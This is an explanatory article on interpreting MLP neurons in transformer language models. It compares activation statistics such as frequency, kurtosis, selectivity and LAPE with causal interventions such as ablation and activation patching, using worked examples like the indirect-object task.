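# Neuron activation statistics and causal interpretability: what each shows and how they are combined

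## Neurons, activations and interventions

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Interpretability researchers try to explain those predictions from the numbers the network computes as it runs. Much of their work concerns neurons, small units found in every layer. A neuron produces one number, its activation, for each token of the input. Running a model over a few million tokens therefore produces a few million numbers per neuron, which is too many to read. Researchers condense them into an activation statistic, such as the neuron's mean activation, the share of tokens on which it is active, or a score for how selectively it responds to one kind of text.

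A neuron that is active on 3% of tokens has an unremarkable activation frequency. Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, found that on average 3.0% of the neurons in T5-Base, a text model from Google, had a nonzero activation on any given input, which means the average neuron was active on 3.0% of inputs. Similar sparsity emerged when they trained on random labels or random inputs, so a low frequency is by itself poor evidence that a neuron has learned to detect anything meaningful. Interpreting the frequency further requires knowing how a neuron is used in the model's computation.

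### From an activation to a prediction

Most of today's language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Each block computes an output from the vector and adds it to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It uses "read" to mean that a block applies a linear projection to the stream, and "write" to mean that a block adds its output to the stream.

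The neurons sit in the middle of the MLP. Each has two sets of learned weights, which Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, treat as the two halves of its anatomy. If x is the normalised residual stream at some token, neuron j has the activation

aⱼ = σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ),

where wⱼ is its input vector, bⱼ a constant and σ a fixed nonlinear function that removes or shrinks negative values. The neuron then adds aⱼvⱼ to the stream, where vⱼ is its output vector. The input weights determine when the neuron is active, and the output weights determine what it adds when it is. Many recent models have a gated MLP, whose neurons multiply two projections of the stream; *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the activation as σ(wⱼ · x) × (gⱼ · x), with gⱼ a second input vector. Such an activation can be strongly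 negative as well as strongly positive. The writing step stays the same.

After the last layer the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the logit, by taking the dot product of the residual stream with a vector that belongs to that token. Experimenters usually compare two candidates. After "The parents" a model should prefer "are" to "is", and the logit difference, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", measures how strongly it does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use this measure to study subject-verb agreement. Write d for the vector of "are" minus the vector of "is". Since the stream is a sum, every term in it makes its own contribution to the logit difference, and that of neuron j is

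aⱼ × (vⱼ · d) / ρ.

Here the model's final normalisation step divides the stream by its overall size, ρ, and d absorbs that step's fixed weights. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) derives the neuron-by-neuron sum, without the normalisation term, and applies it to grammatical number, where one neuron raises the logits of plural nouns relative to singular ones when the preceding word is "these" or "those". The contributions of whole components also add up, and *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses this to split the logit of a model's answer exactly among its attention heads and MLPs.

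An activation statistic summarises aⱼ but does not measure vⱼ · d. Suppose two hypothetical neurons are each active on 3% of tokens, with an activation of 2 when active, and ρ is 1. If vⱼ · d is 0.01 for one neuron and 1.5 for the other, they shift the logit difference by 0.02 and 3, although their activations are the same. The overview *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) states that high activations correspond to a higher impact on later layers and on the output. This is correct for the direct contribution of a single neuron with ρ held fixed, because doubling aⱼ doubles the contribution. But the more active of two neurons does not necessarily matter more. Activation and vⱼ · d might be correlated in trained models, but this would have to be tested by experiment.

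Because vⱼ is fixed, the activation also cannot change which tokens a neuron directly favours relative to others. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) examines a task where this matters. The model must complete a span of years with an end year later than the start year, so the correct answers depend on the prompt. Each neuron can only scale a fixed pattern over the possible years, so no single neuron can do the comparison, and several neurons with different patterns do it together.

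The formula leaves out a neuron's effects through later blocks. What a neuron adds stays in the stream, where every later block can read it, until some block cancels it. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) tried to count how many neurons act mainly through later blocks. They trained a 405-million-parameter model from three random starting points and classified every MLP neuron. About one in twelve moved the next-token logits by more than a quarter of the gap between the two highest logits, and five in six of those were in the last quarter of the layers. About seven in ten had a direct effect below that threshold, but neurons in later layers used what they had written. The threshold is a convention and the models are small, so the proportions may well differ with another threshold or in other models. Studies of single tasks point the same way. *Language Models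 Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that in GPT-J, the MLPs of layers 14 to 18 mostly combine the two numbers into a representation of their sum, and those of layers 19 to 27 read that representation and write the answer to the logits.

An early neuron may therefore contribute almost nothing directly to the answer, even though the answer depends on it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) measured the direct and indirect routes separately for whole MLP layers in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model must name the person who receives something. Knocking out the first MLP reversed the sign of the logit difference between the two names in the sentence, while knocking out any other single MLP had little effect.

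The projection can be misleading even in the final layer, which has no later blocks. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron there whose output vector is unusually long but almost perpendicular to the vectors of all tokens in the vocabulary, so vⱼ · d is close to zero for any pair of words. When they fixed its activation at higher values, ρ rose sharply, all the logits shrank together, and the model's prediction became less certain, while the ranking of the candidates hardly changed. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) examines neurons of this type further and separates their direct effect from the effect that passes through the normalisation.

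### Three questions about one unit

A researcher may want to know what makes a neuron active, what information it carries, or what the model does with that information. These questions can have different answers for the same neuron, but studies often treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

Gurnee and colleagues describe neurons that respond to one particular word, to any token that follows a comma, or to medical text. An activation frequency of 3% gives only the share of tokens on which a neuron is active. To find out what activates it, a researcher has to look at the tokens themselves.

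A neuron's activation carries information about the input if an observer could infer something about the input from it. For example, a neuron that responds after commas carries some information about where clauses end, even though only the comma triggers it. Researchers often measure this information with a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. An observer may be able to draw an inference that the model never makes, so *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) distinguishes information that is observable in activations from information that the model causally uses.

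A neuron's effect on the model's output depends on the neuron's output vector and on all the layers above it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) accordingly describes a neuron's input behaviour and output behaviour under separate headings. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) accounted for this difference in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*. They wanted to find the neurons that support knowledge of different cultures, but their test questions all named a country, and a neuron might score highly just by responding to the name. So they wrote a second set of questions, in which the answer was a country mentioned in a short passage and cultural knowledge didn't help, and they discarded the neurons that scored highest on it. The neurons they kept made up less than 1% of the total. Suppressing them lowered performance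 on cultural benchmarks by up to 30% and left performance on general language tests largely unaffected.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they are active for several unrelated kinds of input. For such a neuron, the 3% could consist of 2% legal prose and 1% recipes. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) connects polysemanticity with superposition, in which a model represents a vast number of concepts as combinations of neuron activations. A narrow dataset can hide polysemanticity. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) repeats an earlier warning about an "interpretability illusion", in which a neuron shows a consistent pattern on one dataset but responds to different concepts on another. Any activation statistic therefore describes a neuron's behavior on a particular dataset.

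### Observation and intervention

Researchers collect activation statistics by observation, running the model and recording its activations without changing them. In an intervention, they set a unit's activation to another value, let the rest of the computation run, and compare the output with the original. The unit's causal effect is the change in a specified measure of the output, such as the logit difference. The new value may be zero or the unit's average activation (ablation), or a value recorded on a contrasting input (activation patching).

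*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal claims to set out what each kind of evidence can support. In its example of a model that refuses some requests, let h be the model's internal representation at one layer and y the event of refusal. Observation can establish that p(y | h) differs from p(y), meaning that h helps to predict refusal, but not that this layer produces the refusal, since an earlier layer may encode something else that affects both h and y. An intervention estimates p(y | do(h := h′)), the probability of refusal once the experimenter has set h to h′, which can distinguish between these two explanations.

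The conclusion covers only the edit and the conditions that the experimenter tried. Refusal may have other mechanisms, and the effect may not hold for a new kind of jailbreak. Joshi and colleagues rank counterfactual claims above this kind of conclusion. A counterfactual claim is about what the model would have done on a particular prompt under an intervention that nobody carried out. They regard most such claims as unverifiable without controlled supervision.

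Interventions can show that a neuron matters for a prediction without showing which concepts it has learned. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, describe this problem for attribution scores, which estimate causal effects from gradients. They also point out the converse problem, that methods based on text statistics or probes do not in themselves show whether a neuron matters to the model's performance.

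### What studies count as a neuron

From here on, "neuron" means one hidden unit of a transformer's MLP, measured after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection, the matrix of output vectors vⱼ. *Language-Specific Neurons* (2024) defines the term the same way and counts a neuron as activated when its value exceeds zero. Yamamoto and colleagues object to that threshold because negative activations also carry information.

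Other definitions are much wider. Sajjad and colleagues count every output dimension of any component, so a layer of BERT-base has 768 neurons and one of its attention heads has 64. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024) defines a neuron as any row or column of a parameter matrix in attention or the MLP. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) includes the columns of the attention value matrix. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) pairs a row of a head's value matrix with a column of its output matrix and calls the pair an "attention neuron". Yamamoto and colleagues count the gate units of the MLP and the query, key and value units of attention.

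These choices affect the numbers. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) select the top 0.5% of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and obtain 5,570, which implies a total of about 1.1 million. Counting only MLP neurons, the model has about 459,000 (32 layers of 14,336), and 0.5% of those would be fewer than 2,300. Where activations are measured matters even within the MLP. Arora and colleagues needed about a hundred times fewer units to account for subject-verb agreement when they used activations before the down-projection instead of the MLP's outputs after it. Percentages of neurons from different studies are comparable only if the studies counted the same units in the same place.

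### Three positions

Researchers disagree about what evidence an explanation of a model should rest on. Some think a neuron's activations over a large, varied body of text are enough to identify its role. Others think only an intervention can show what a neuron does, because a model may not use the information an observer can read from its activations. A third group doubts that single neurons are the right thing to study with either method, and studies combinations of neurons instead. They find these combinations with probes or with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that reconstruct a model's activations from a few active units in a much larger dictionary.

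## The case for reading a neuron's role from activation statistics

Activation statistics take less compute to collect than any other evidence about neurons. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (*Neurons in Large Language Models*, 2023) used a single GPU to record neuron activations in OPT, a family of models from Meta with up to 66 billion parameters. The largest models don't fit on one GPU, so the researchers loaded one layer at a time and left the rest in main memory. They ran only forward passes and computed no gradients.

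One pass over a text is enough to record the activations of every neuron in a model. The 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 has about 2.29 million neurons by the count in *Language-Specific Neurons*. Ablating them one at a time takes another 2.29 million passes, and ablating every pair takes about 2.6 trillion. Attribution scores avoid most of these passes, but they are estimates, and the researcher must first choose an output to explain.

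Activation statistics also require no prior hypothesis. An intervention needs a task, and a probe needs labelled examples, so a probe can only find concepts that somebody has already annotated, as Sajjad and colleagues point out. While counting how often neurons were active, Voita and colleagues noticed some that were active only on the first few tokens of a text, though they had not been looking for neurons that track position. The recorded activations are direct evidence of what makes a neuron active, and they come from the model's ordinary operation, whereas an intervention can put the network into a state that no real text would produce.

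### Mean, frequency, skew and kurtosis

Let a₁, …, a_N be a neuron's activations on the N tokens of a dataset, and s their standard deviation. Four common statistics are:

mean: μ = (1/N) Σ aₜ

frequency: f = (number of tokens with aₜ > 0) / N

skew: (1/N) Σ ((aₜ − μ)/s)³

kurtosis: (1/N) Σ ((aₜ − μ)/s)⁴

Skew is positive when the distribution has a long tail of high values. Kurtosis is high when a few extreme values account for most of the variance. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

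| Neuron | Mean | Frequency | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10 on 1% of tokens, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 1% | 9.8 | 98 |
| B: 0.1 on every token | 0.1 | 100% | undefined | undefined |
| C: 0.001 on 1% of tokens, otherwise 0 | 0.00001 | 1% | 9.8 | 98 |

A and B have the same mean, but A is rarely active and B never changes. Kurtosis separates them. A's standard deviation is 0.995, so its activation on an active token is about 9.95 standard deviations above the mean. The fourth power of 9.95 is about 9,800. Only 1% of tokens are active and the rest add almost nothing, so A's kurtosis is about 98. B has a standard deviation of zero, so its skew and kurtosis are undefined.

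Kurtosis, by contrast, ignores scale, so A and C have the same kurtosis although A's activations are 10,000 times larger. Frequency also ignores scale. None of the four statistics depends on which tokens the neuron was active on, so none can show that a neuron is polysemantic.

Published values of these statistics are often not comparable. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) subtracts 3 from the kurtosis, which would give A a score of 95, while *CRANE* (2026) does not. The first paper applies the formula to the scores that a neuron's weights give to each token in the vocabulary, and the second applies it to estimates of a neuron's relevance in one language. Gurnee and colleagues compute mean, skew and kurtosis from the pre-activation, the value before the nonlinearity. The nonlinearity itself creates skew. If a pre-activation is normally distributed around zero,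 its skew is 0, but replacing its negative values with zeros raises the skew to 1.6.

Frequency also depends on the architecture. OPT's nonlinearity, ReLU, turns every negative value into zero, so "active" means nonzero. GPT-2's nonlinearity can output small negative values, which a count of positive values treats as inactive. For gated MLPs, *Language-Specific Neurons* checks only the sign of the gate, σ(wⱼ · x), so a neuron counts as active even when the other projection makes its activation strongly negative.

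A low frequency suggests that a neuron detects something rare, but some neurons are active nearly all the time. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes seven that are active on 79% to 91% of tokens. One of them is active in the middle of clauses and inactive at their boundaries, so its role is easiest to infer from where it is inactive. Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all neurons with a very high frequency have input and output vectors that point in nearly opposite directions. Such a neuron is activated by a pattern in the residual stream and partly erases that pattern. They say they could not fully explain this result.

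### Selectivity for a class, a position or a language

The remaining statistics compare a neuron's activations across kinds of input. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted one from neuroscience for units in image classifiers. Let m₁ be the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and m₂ its mean activation on all the other classes. The class selectivity index is

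(m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂).

The index is 0 if the unit's mean activation is the same for every class and 1 if the unit is active for only one class. This range assumes that activations are never negative, which was true of the ReLU networks studied. Class means of 0.9 and 0.1 give an index of 0.8, and so do 0.009 and 0.001, because the index depends only on the ratio of the means.

Morcos and colleagues note a further weakness, that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score. Suppose there are ten equally common classes. A unit with activation 1 on five of them and 0 on the other five has m₁ = 1 and m₂ = 4/9, so its index is only 0.38, while a unit with activation 1 on a single class and 0 on the rest scores 1. Yet the first unit is more informative. Observing it always halves the number of possible classes, which gives 0.69 nats of information (the nat is the unit used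 with natural logarithms), while observing the second gives 0.33 nats on average. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, the average amount one learns about one variable by observing another, and also used ablation to test whether selective units matter to the network's output.

Voita and colleagues used mutual information to find neurons that respond to position. They fed the models texts of T = 2,048 tokens and recorded, for each neuron, its overall frequency f and its frequency fₚ at each position p. The mutual information between being active and position is

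I = (1/T) Σₚ [fₚ log(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f))].

A neuron that is always active in the first half of a text and never in the second half scores 0.69 nats, the maximum, while one that is active equally often at every position scores 0. A neuron counted as positional if it scored above 0.05. This cut-off can exclude neurons that are active at very few positions, even when position alone determines their activation. For example, a neuron active on exactly the first ten tokens of every text would score about 0.03.

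For languages, *Language-Specific Neurons* introduced language activation probability entropy (LAPE). The researcher runs the model on text in each of several languages and records the neuron's frequency pₖ in language k. Dividing each frequency by their sum gives p′ₖ, and the score is the entropy of the result:

LAPE = −Σₖ p′ₖ log p′ₖ.

Low entropy means the neuron is active mainly in one or two languages. With three languages, normalised values of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 give an entropy of 0.39 nats, and three equal values give 1.10. Normalisation discards the overall level, so raw frequencies of 72%, 4% and 4% produce the same score as 0.72%, 0.04% and 0.04%. The method therefore takes the neurons with the lowest 1% of scores and keeps only those whose frequency in at least one language exceeds a threshold, set at the 95th percentile of all frequencies. In the largest LLaMA-2 model this threshold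 was 51.5%. A neuron active only on one common Japanese particle would have zero entropy, the lowest possible, but would be excluded because its frequency would be below the threshold.

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applied LAPE to programming languages, warns that these settings strongly affect how many neurons qualify and which ones. The label "language-specific" can also mislead because, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out, a neuron shared by several languages still receives it if its entropy is low enough. *Language-Specific Neurons* found that about a quarter of the neurons for Chinese and Japanese were the same, and suggested shared characters as the reason. If so, these neurons may be responding to a writing system. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script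 Over Linguistic Structure* (2026), which uses LAPE to select its neurons, makes a similar claim in its title.

### What researchers have found with statistics

Voita and colleagues first measured how often neurons activate. They ran OPT models on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, court opinions, medical abstracts, code and other text, and found many "dead" neurons that never activated. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of neurons were dead. This sparsity was all in the first half of the network, and it was greater in larger models.

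Many of the live neurons in these early layers responded to particular words. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as a token detector if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and it was active at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors. Most responded to variants of a single word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". The detectors in any one layer covered at most about 1,500 tokens, but different layers mostly covered different tokens, and together they covered over 10,000. Other neurons responded to sequences of two or three tokens.

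The positional neurons were more surprising because, under a common theory, each MLP neuron matches a pattern in the text and promotes suitable next tokens. Ten neurons in the second layer of the smallest OPT model were each active in regularly spaced ranges of positions, whatever the text was about. Their ranges were shifted copies of one another and together covered the whole text. The larger models had no such periodic neurons and tracked position more coarsely. A small model that Voita and colleagues trained without positional encoding also developed positional neurons.

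The 350-million-parameter OPT model had no dead neurons, and its activations were not sparse in the same way. It applies normalisation after each block, while the other OPT models apply it before. A seemingly minor design choice can thus change the statistics of a whole model, which is a reason to check whether findings about OPT hold for newer architectures.

Gurnee and colleagues instead looked for neurons that reappear in separately trained models, reasoning that such neurons are likely to have an interpretable role. They ran five copies of GPT-2, trained from different random starting points, on 100 million tokens and correlated the activations of every neuron in one copy with those of every neuron in the others. Because the best match among tens of thousands of candidates may be fairly good by luck, they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer, and subtracted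 the best correlation from that second search. They called a neuron universal if this excess correlation was above 0.5, but conceded that no principled threshold exists.

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons counted as universal, and the share was between 1% and 5% across the models tested. The universal neurons activated rarely. Their pre-activations were usually negative and occasionally very positive, which gave them high skew and kurtosis. The other neurons typically had a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, like a normal distribution. We would expect high kurtosis and low frequency from a neuron that detects one specific thing, and many universal neurons did seem to do that when Gurnee and colleagues inspected them.

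To sort these neurons into families, they wrote several hundred yes-or-no labels for tokens, such as "contains a digit" or "is a plural noun", and measured how much of a neuron's variance each label explained:

1 − [(1 − β) Var(a | no) + β Var(a | yes)] / Var(a),

where β is the share of tokens with the label. If neuron A above is active on every occurrence of one word and nowhere else, the label for that word scores 1. If the word accounts for only half of its active tokens, the label scores about 0.5, which tells the researcher to look for another trigger. Besides neurons for single words, previous tokens and topics, the tests found some for position and for grammatical categories. For 18 of the 26 letters of the English alphabet there was a universal neuron that responded to that letter.

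These were small models, and later work has mostly refined the findings on models of similar size. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five GPT-2 small models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% at one quarter of training to 5.71% at three quarters, and over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions far more than zeroing all the other neurons did. The measured share depends on the threshold for counting a neuron as universal. At the last checkpoint, it was 11.33% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.41% with a threshold of 0.6.

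Researchers have also extended the approach to other properties. *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)* (2025) looks for neurons whose activations rise and fall at the rate at which phrases or sentences recur in the input, and reports such neurons in all six language models it examined. They made up at most 11% of the MLP neurons in any layer of Llama 2, and at most 4.5% in Llama 3.1. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) measures the share of a neuron's total activation energy that comes from a single cluster of inputs, so far only in small networks trained on artificial data with 50 clusters.

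The language neurons give more reason for caution. In the largest LLaMA-2 model, LAPE selected about 23,000 neurons, most of them in the first and last layers. English had only 836, while each of the other six languages had about 5,000 or 6,000. *Language-Specific Neurons* attributes this to the model's dominant language needing fewer dedicated neurons. But a neuron that supports English and is also active on French or Vietnamese text has high entropy, so LAPE would not select it even if it were indispensable for English. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares LAPE with a newer method that also finds language neurons mainly in the early and late layers. In the first ten layers, LAPE selected 275 neurons and the new method 164, with only 49 in common. The choice of statistic seems to change which neurons are selected but not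 their broad distribution across layers.

### From strongly activating texts to a description

These statistics don't provide a verbal description of what a neuron responds to. To get one, researchers usually collect the texts on which the neuron's activation is highest and look for what they have in common. Sajjad and colleagues describe an early version by Kádár and colleagues (2017), who took the top 20 five-word contexts for each neuron and named the shared concept by hand. More recently, researchers have had a language model read the texts and write the description. They check the description by giving a second model, the simulator, only the description and some new texts, and having it predict the neuron's activation on them. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so the procedure needs no human judgement.

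The top texts can mislead, because they may resemble one another for reasons that have little to do with the neuron. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this in Google's language model BERT. The paper used "neuron" for each of the 768 numbers in the vector that BERT's final layer computes for a marker at the start of each sentence, although these are not MLP units. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described people taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who had only one of these datasets would have confidently misdescribed the neuron.

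This was typical. Across the four datasets, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They found patterns about as often for random weighted combinations of the 768 numbers (82% of cases) as for single neurons (80%), but in only 14% of random sets of sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute both results to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be similar. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so different kinds of sentences are furthest out in each.

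Some patterns did hold across datasets. For 915 common tokens, Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs within a single dataset. It was true of 1.9% in all four datasets, which is still far more than chance would produce. There is also reason to expect clearer patterns from MLP neurons than from the individual numbers in BERT's final vector. Voita and colleagues argue that because the nonlinearity acts on each MLP neuron separately, single neurons are more likely to correspond to something meaningful than arbitrary combinations of neurons are. Using varied data can reduce the risk of an illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) checked that the top texts for each of its neurons came from at least two different sources, but acknowledged that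 the illusion could still occur.

Even in varied data, the texts that activate a neuron most strongly may not be representative of its role. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) studied components of the hidden state, which they also call neurons, on news articles from four categories. For one component in a Llama model, articles near the mean activation for science and technology were about microchips. Those near the upper end mixed technology with business, such as a pricing plan for Wi-Fi access, and those near the lower end mixed it with sport and world news. From the top texts alone, this component would have looked partly like a business neuron. Haider and colleagues instead assign each concept c a range of activations, μ_c ± τs_c, where μ_c and s_c are the mean and standard deviation on texts about c and τ sets the width. This works best when the ranges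 for different concepts barely overlap, which they found to be common in later layers and less so in early ones.

A neuron's most negative activations can matter as much as its highest ones. Arora and colleagues describe a neuron whose highest activations are on the English pronoun "it" and whose most negative are on various Russian nouns and pronouns, and they label the two ends separately.

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) addresses polysemantic neurons by writing several descriptions for each one. A language model first drafts broad explanations from the top texts, keeping every plausible pattern. It then splits these drafts into simple conditions of the form "this neuron activates when …". A clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings and picks one representative per group. Finally, the language model rewrites each representative for up to five rounds, producing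 eight candidates per round and keeping the one with the best simulator score.

They tested this on three models, in four layers of each. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B received 4.5 to 5.5 descriptions on average, depending on the layer, and neurons in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B received 2.2 to 2.5. The rewriting step raised the average correlation in every layer by 0.05 to 0.10, bringing it to between 0.39 and 0.66. Even the highest average corresponds to less than half of the variance in a neuron's activation (0.66² is 0.44).

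The published examples show that the number of descriptions is a poor measure of polysemanticity. One neuron in layer 5 of the Llama model has three descriptions: the token "Rolla" (a university town in Missouri), towns known for an institution or event, and any town in the world. These are nested versions of one idea. The first draft description of another neuron in that layer was about words like "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of its six final descriptions is about calculation, and two mention the "#" character in code.

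Liu and colleagues also tested only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which excludes the rare, specific detectors that Voita and colleagues found in large numbers. In their numerical comparison, the baseline was their own method without the rewriting step. They compared NeuronScope with an existing description method only by printing examples side by side, so the advantage of several descriptions over one is plausible but unmeasured.

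### What statistics settle without an intervention

An activation statistic is sufficient evidence about a neuron's effect in one case, when the neuron's activation aⱼ is exactly zero on every token of a dataset. The neuron's addition to the residual stream, aⱼvⱼ, is then also zero, so the neuron contributes nothing on that dataset, either directly or through later layers, and setting it to zero would change nothing. For some early layers of OPT's 66-billion-parameter model, a researcher can therefore exclude more than 70% of the neurons from any explanation of how the model processes those texts, without running any ablations.

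The conclusion holds only for the dataset. Voita and colleagues note that a dead neuron may be one that no input can activate, or one whose trigger is too rare to have appeared in the dataset. If tokens were independent draws, zero activations in 20 million tokens would imply, with 95% confidence, that the neuron is active on fewer than one token in about 6.7 million. But tokens within a document are far from independent, and a new kind of text could contain the trigger many times. The argument also requires exact zeros, which ReLU produces routinely. The smoother nonlinearities in GPT-2 and most recent models usually produce a small nonzero value instead, which may still affect the model's output.

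A constant activation is nearly as conclusive. Neuron B activates at 0.1 on every token, so it carries no information about the dataset and a probe could learn nothing from it. But it still adds the same vector to the residual stream each time, and the model may depend on that vector.

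## The case for intervening on the neuron

Recordings of ordinary runs cannot show whether a model depends on a constant activation, because that is a matter of what would happen if the activation were different. Some researchers think every claim about what a neuron does for a model is also about what would happen if its activation were different. The claim that a neuron helps a model choose "are" over "is" implies that a different activation would have weakened or strengthened the model's preference for "are". The natural test is to change the activation and look at the output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, defend a general version of this view, in which explaining a model's predictions means finding the details of its mechanism that affect them.

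Neural networks are unusually well suited to such tests. As Geiger and colleagues point out, researchers can measure and set every number inside a network exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. They treat a network as a set of equations, one for each variable, and define a hard intervention as replacing some of these equations with constants. For neuron j, this means replacing aⱼ = σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ) with aⱼ = c. If m is the chosen measure of the output, the causal effect on a given input is

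m(input | do(aⱼ := c)) − m(input).

The main choice for the experimenter is the value of c.

### The indirect-object task

Much of the work on interventions uses a single task, called indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a model should predict "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, whose name appears twice.

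*Interpretability in the Wild* introduced the task, using sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small's logit for the indirect object was on average 3.56 higher than its logit for the subject. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The indirect object had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, presumably because it compares the correct name with every other token, not just the subject.

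### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Zero ablation sets aⱼ to 0, so the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream. But zero is an arbitrary value for most neurons, and later layers may rely on a neuron's average activation as a fixed offset. *Interpretability in the Wild* suggests this as a reason zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small.

Mean ablation sets aⱼ to its average over a reference dataset. This removes the information that varies across the dataset and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of dataset determines what the experiment tests. In every IOI sentence, for example, one name occurs twice. If a component signals this repetition, its average over IOI sentences still contains the signal, and mean ablation would make the component look irrelevant. The IOI researchers therefore averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went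 to the shop, Carol gave a drink to". They also computed a separate average for each template to preserve grammatical information, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

The mean may be a value that the neuron never takes. Neuron A in the earlier table has a mean of 0.1, but its activation is always 0 or 10. Resample ablation instead inserts the neuron's activation from another input, often one drawn at random. The model does produce this value, but its combination with the other activations may still be unnatural.

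### Activation patching

To complete an IOI sentence, a model has to process English, predict that a name comes next, and pick the right name. Ablating a neuron that contributes to any of these steps can lower performance. Activation patching isolates one of these steps by using two prompts that differ only in the detail of interest. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends it over ablation in most situations.

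Let the clean prompt be "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and the corrupted prompt "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to". The correct answer changes from "Mary" to "John", while the grammar, the topic and the need for a name stay the same. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a procedure with three runs:

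1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, replacing one activation with the saved clean one.

If LD is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" in each run, the normalised patching effect is

(LD_patched − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt).

A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. For example, if LD is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted prompt and −2.4 after the patch, the score is 0.1.

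In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda applies this procedure to the residual stream of GPT-2 small, one layer and one token position at a time. Patches at positions before the second subject have no effect, because the two prompts are identical up to that point. In the early layers, only patches at the second subject restore the answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the final token, where the model makes its prediction. The experiment locates the information about the repeated name but doesn't show how the model uses it. Nanda notes that the results would also fit a model that moves the subject's name to the final position and only there detects that it is a repeat.

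### Necessity and sufficiency

Denoising inserts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Noising inserts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the original activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The results can differ because the rest of the model is in a different state in each case.

Suppose a model gives the right answer only if components P and Q both have their clean values. Noising either one makes the answer wrong, but denoising only one doesn't restore the right answer, because the other is still corrupted. If instead either component is enough, denoising one restores the right answer, but noising one has no effect because the other is still clean. A researcher who only uses noising will therefore miss components that can substitute for each other, and one who only uses denoising will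 miss components that work only together.

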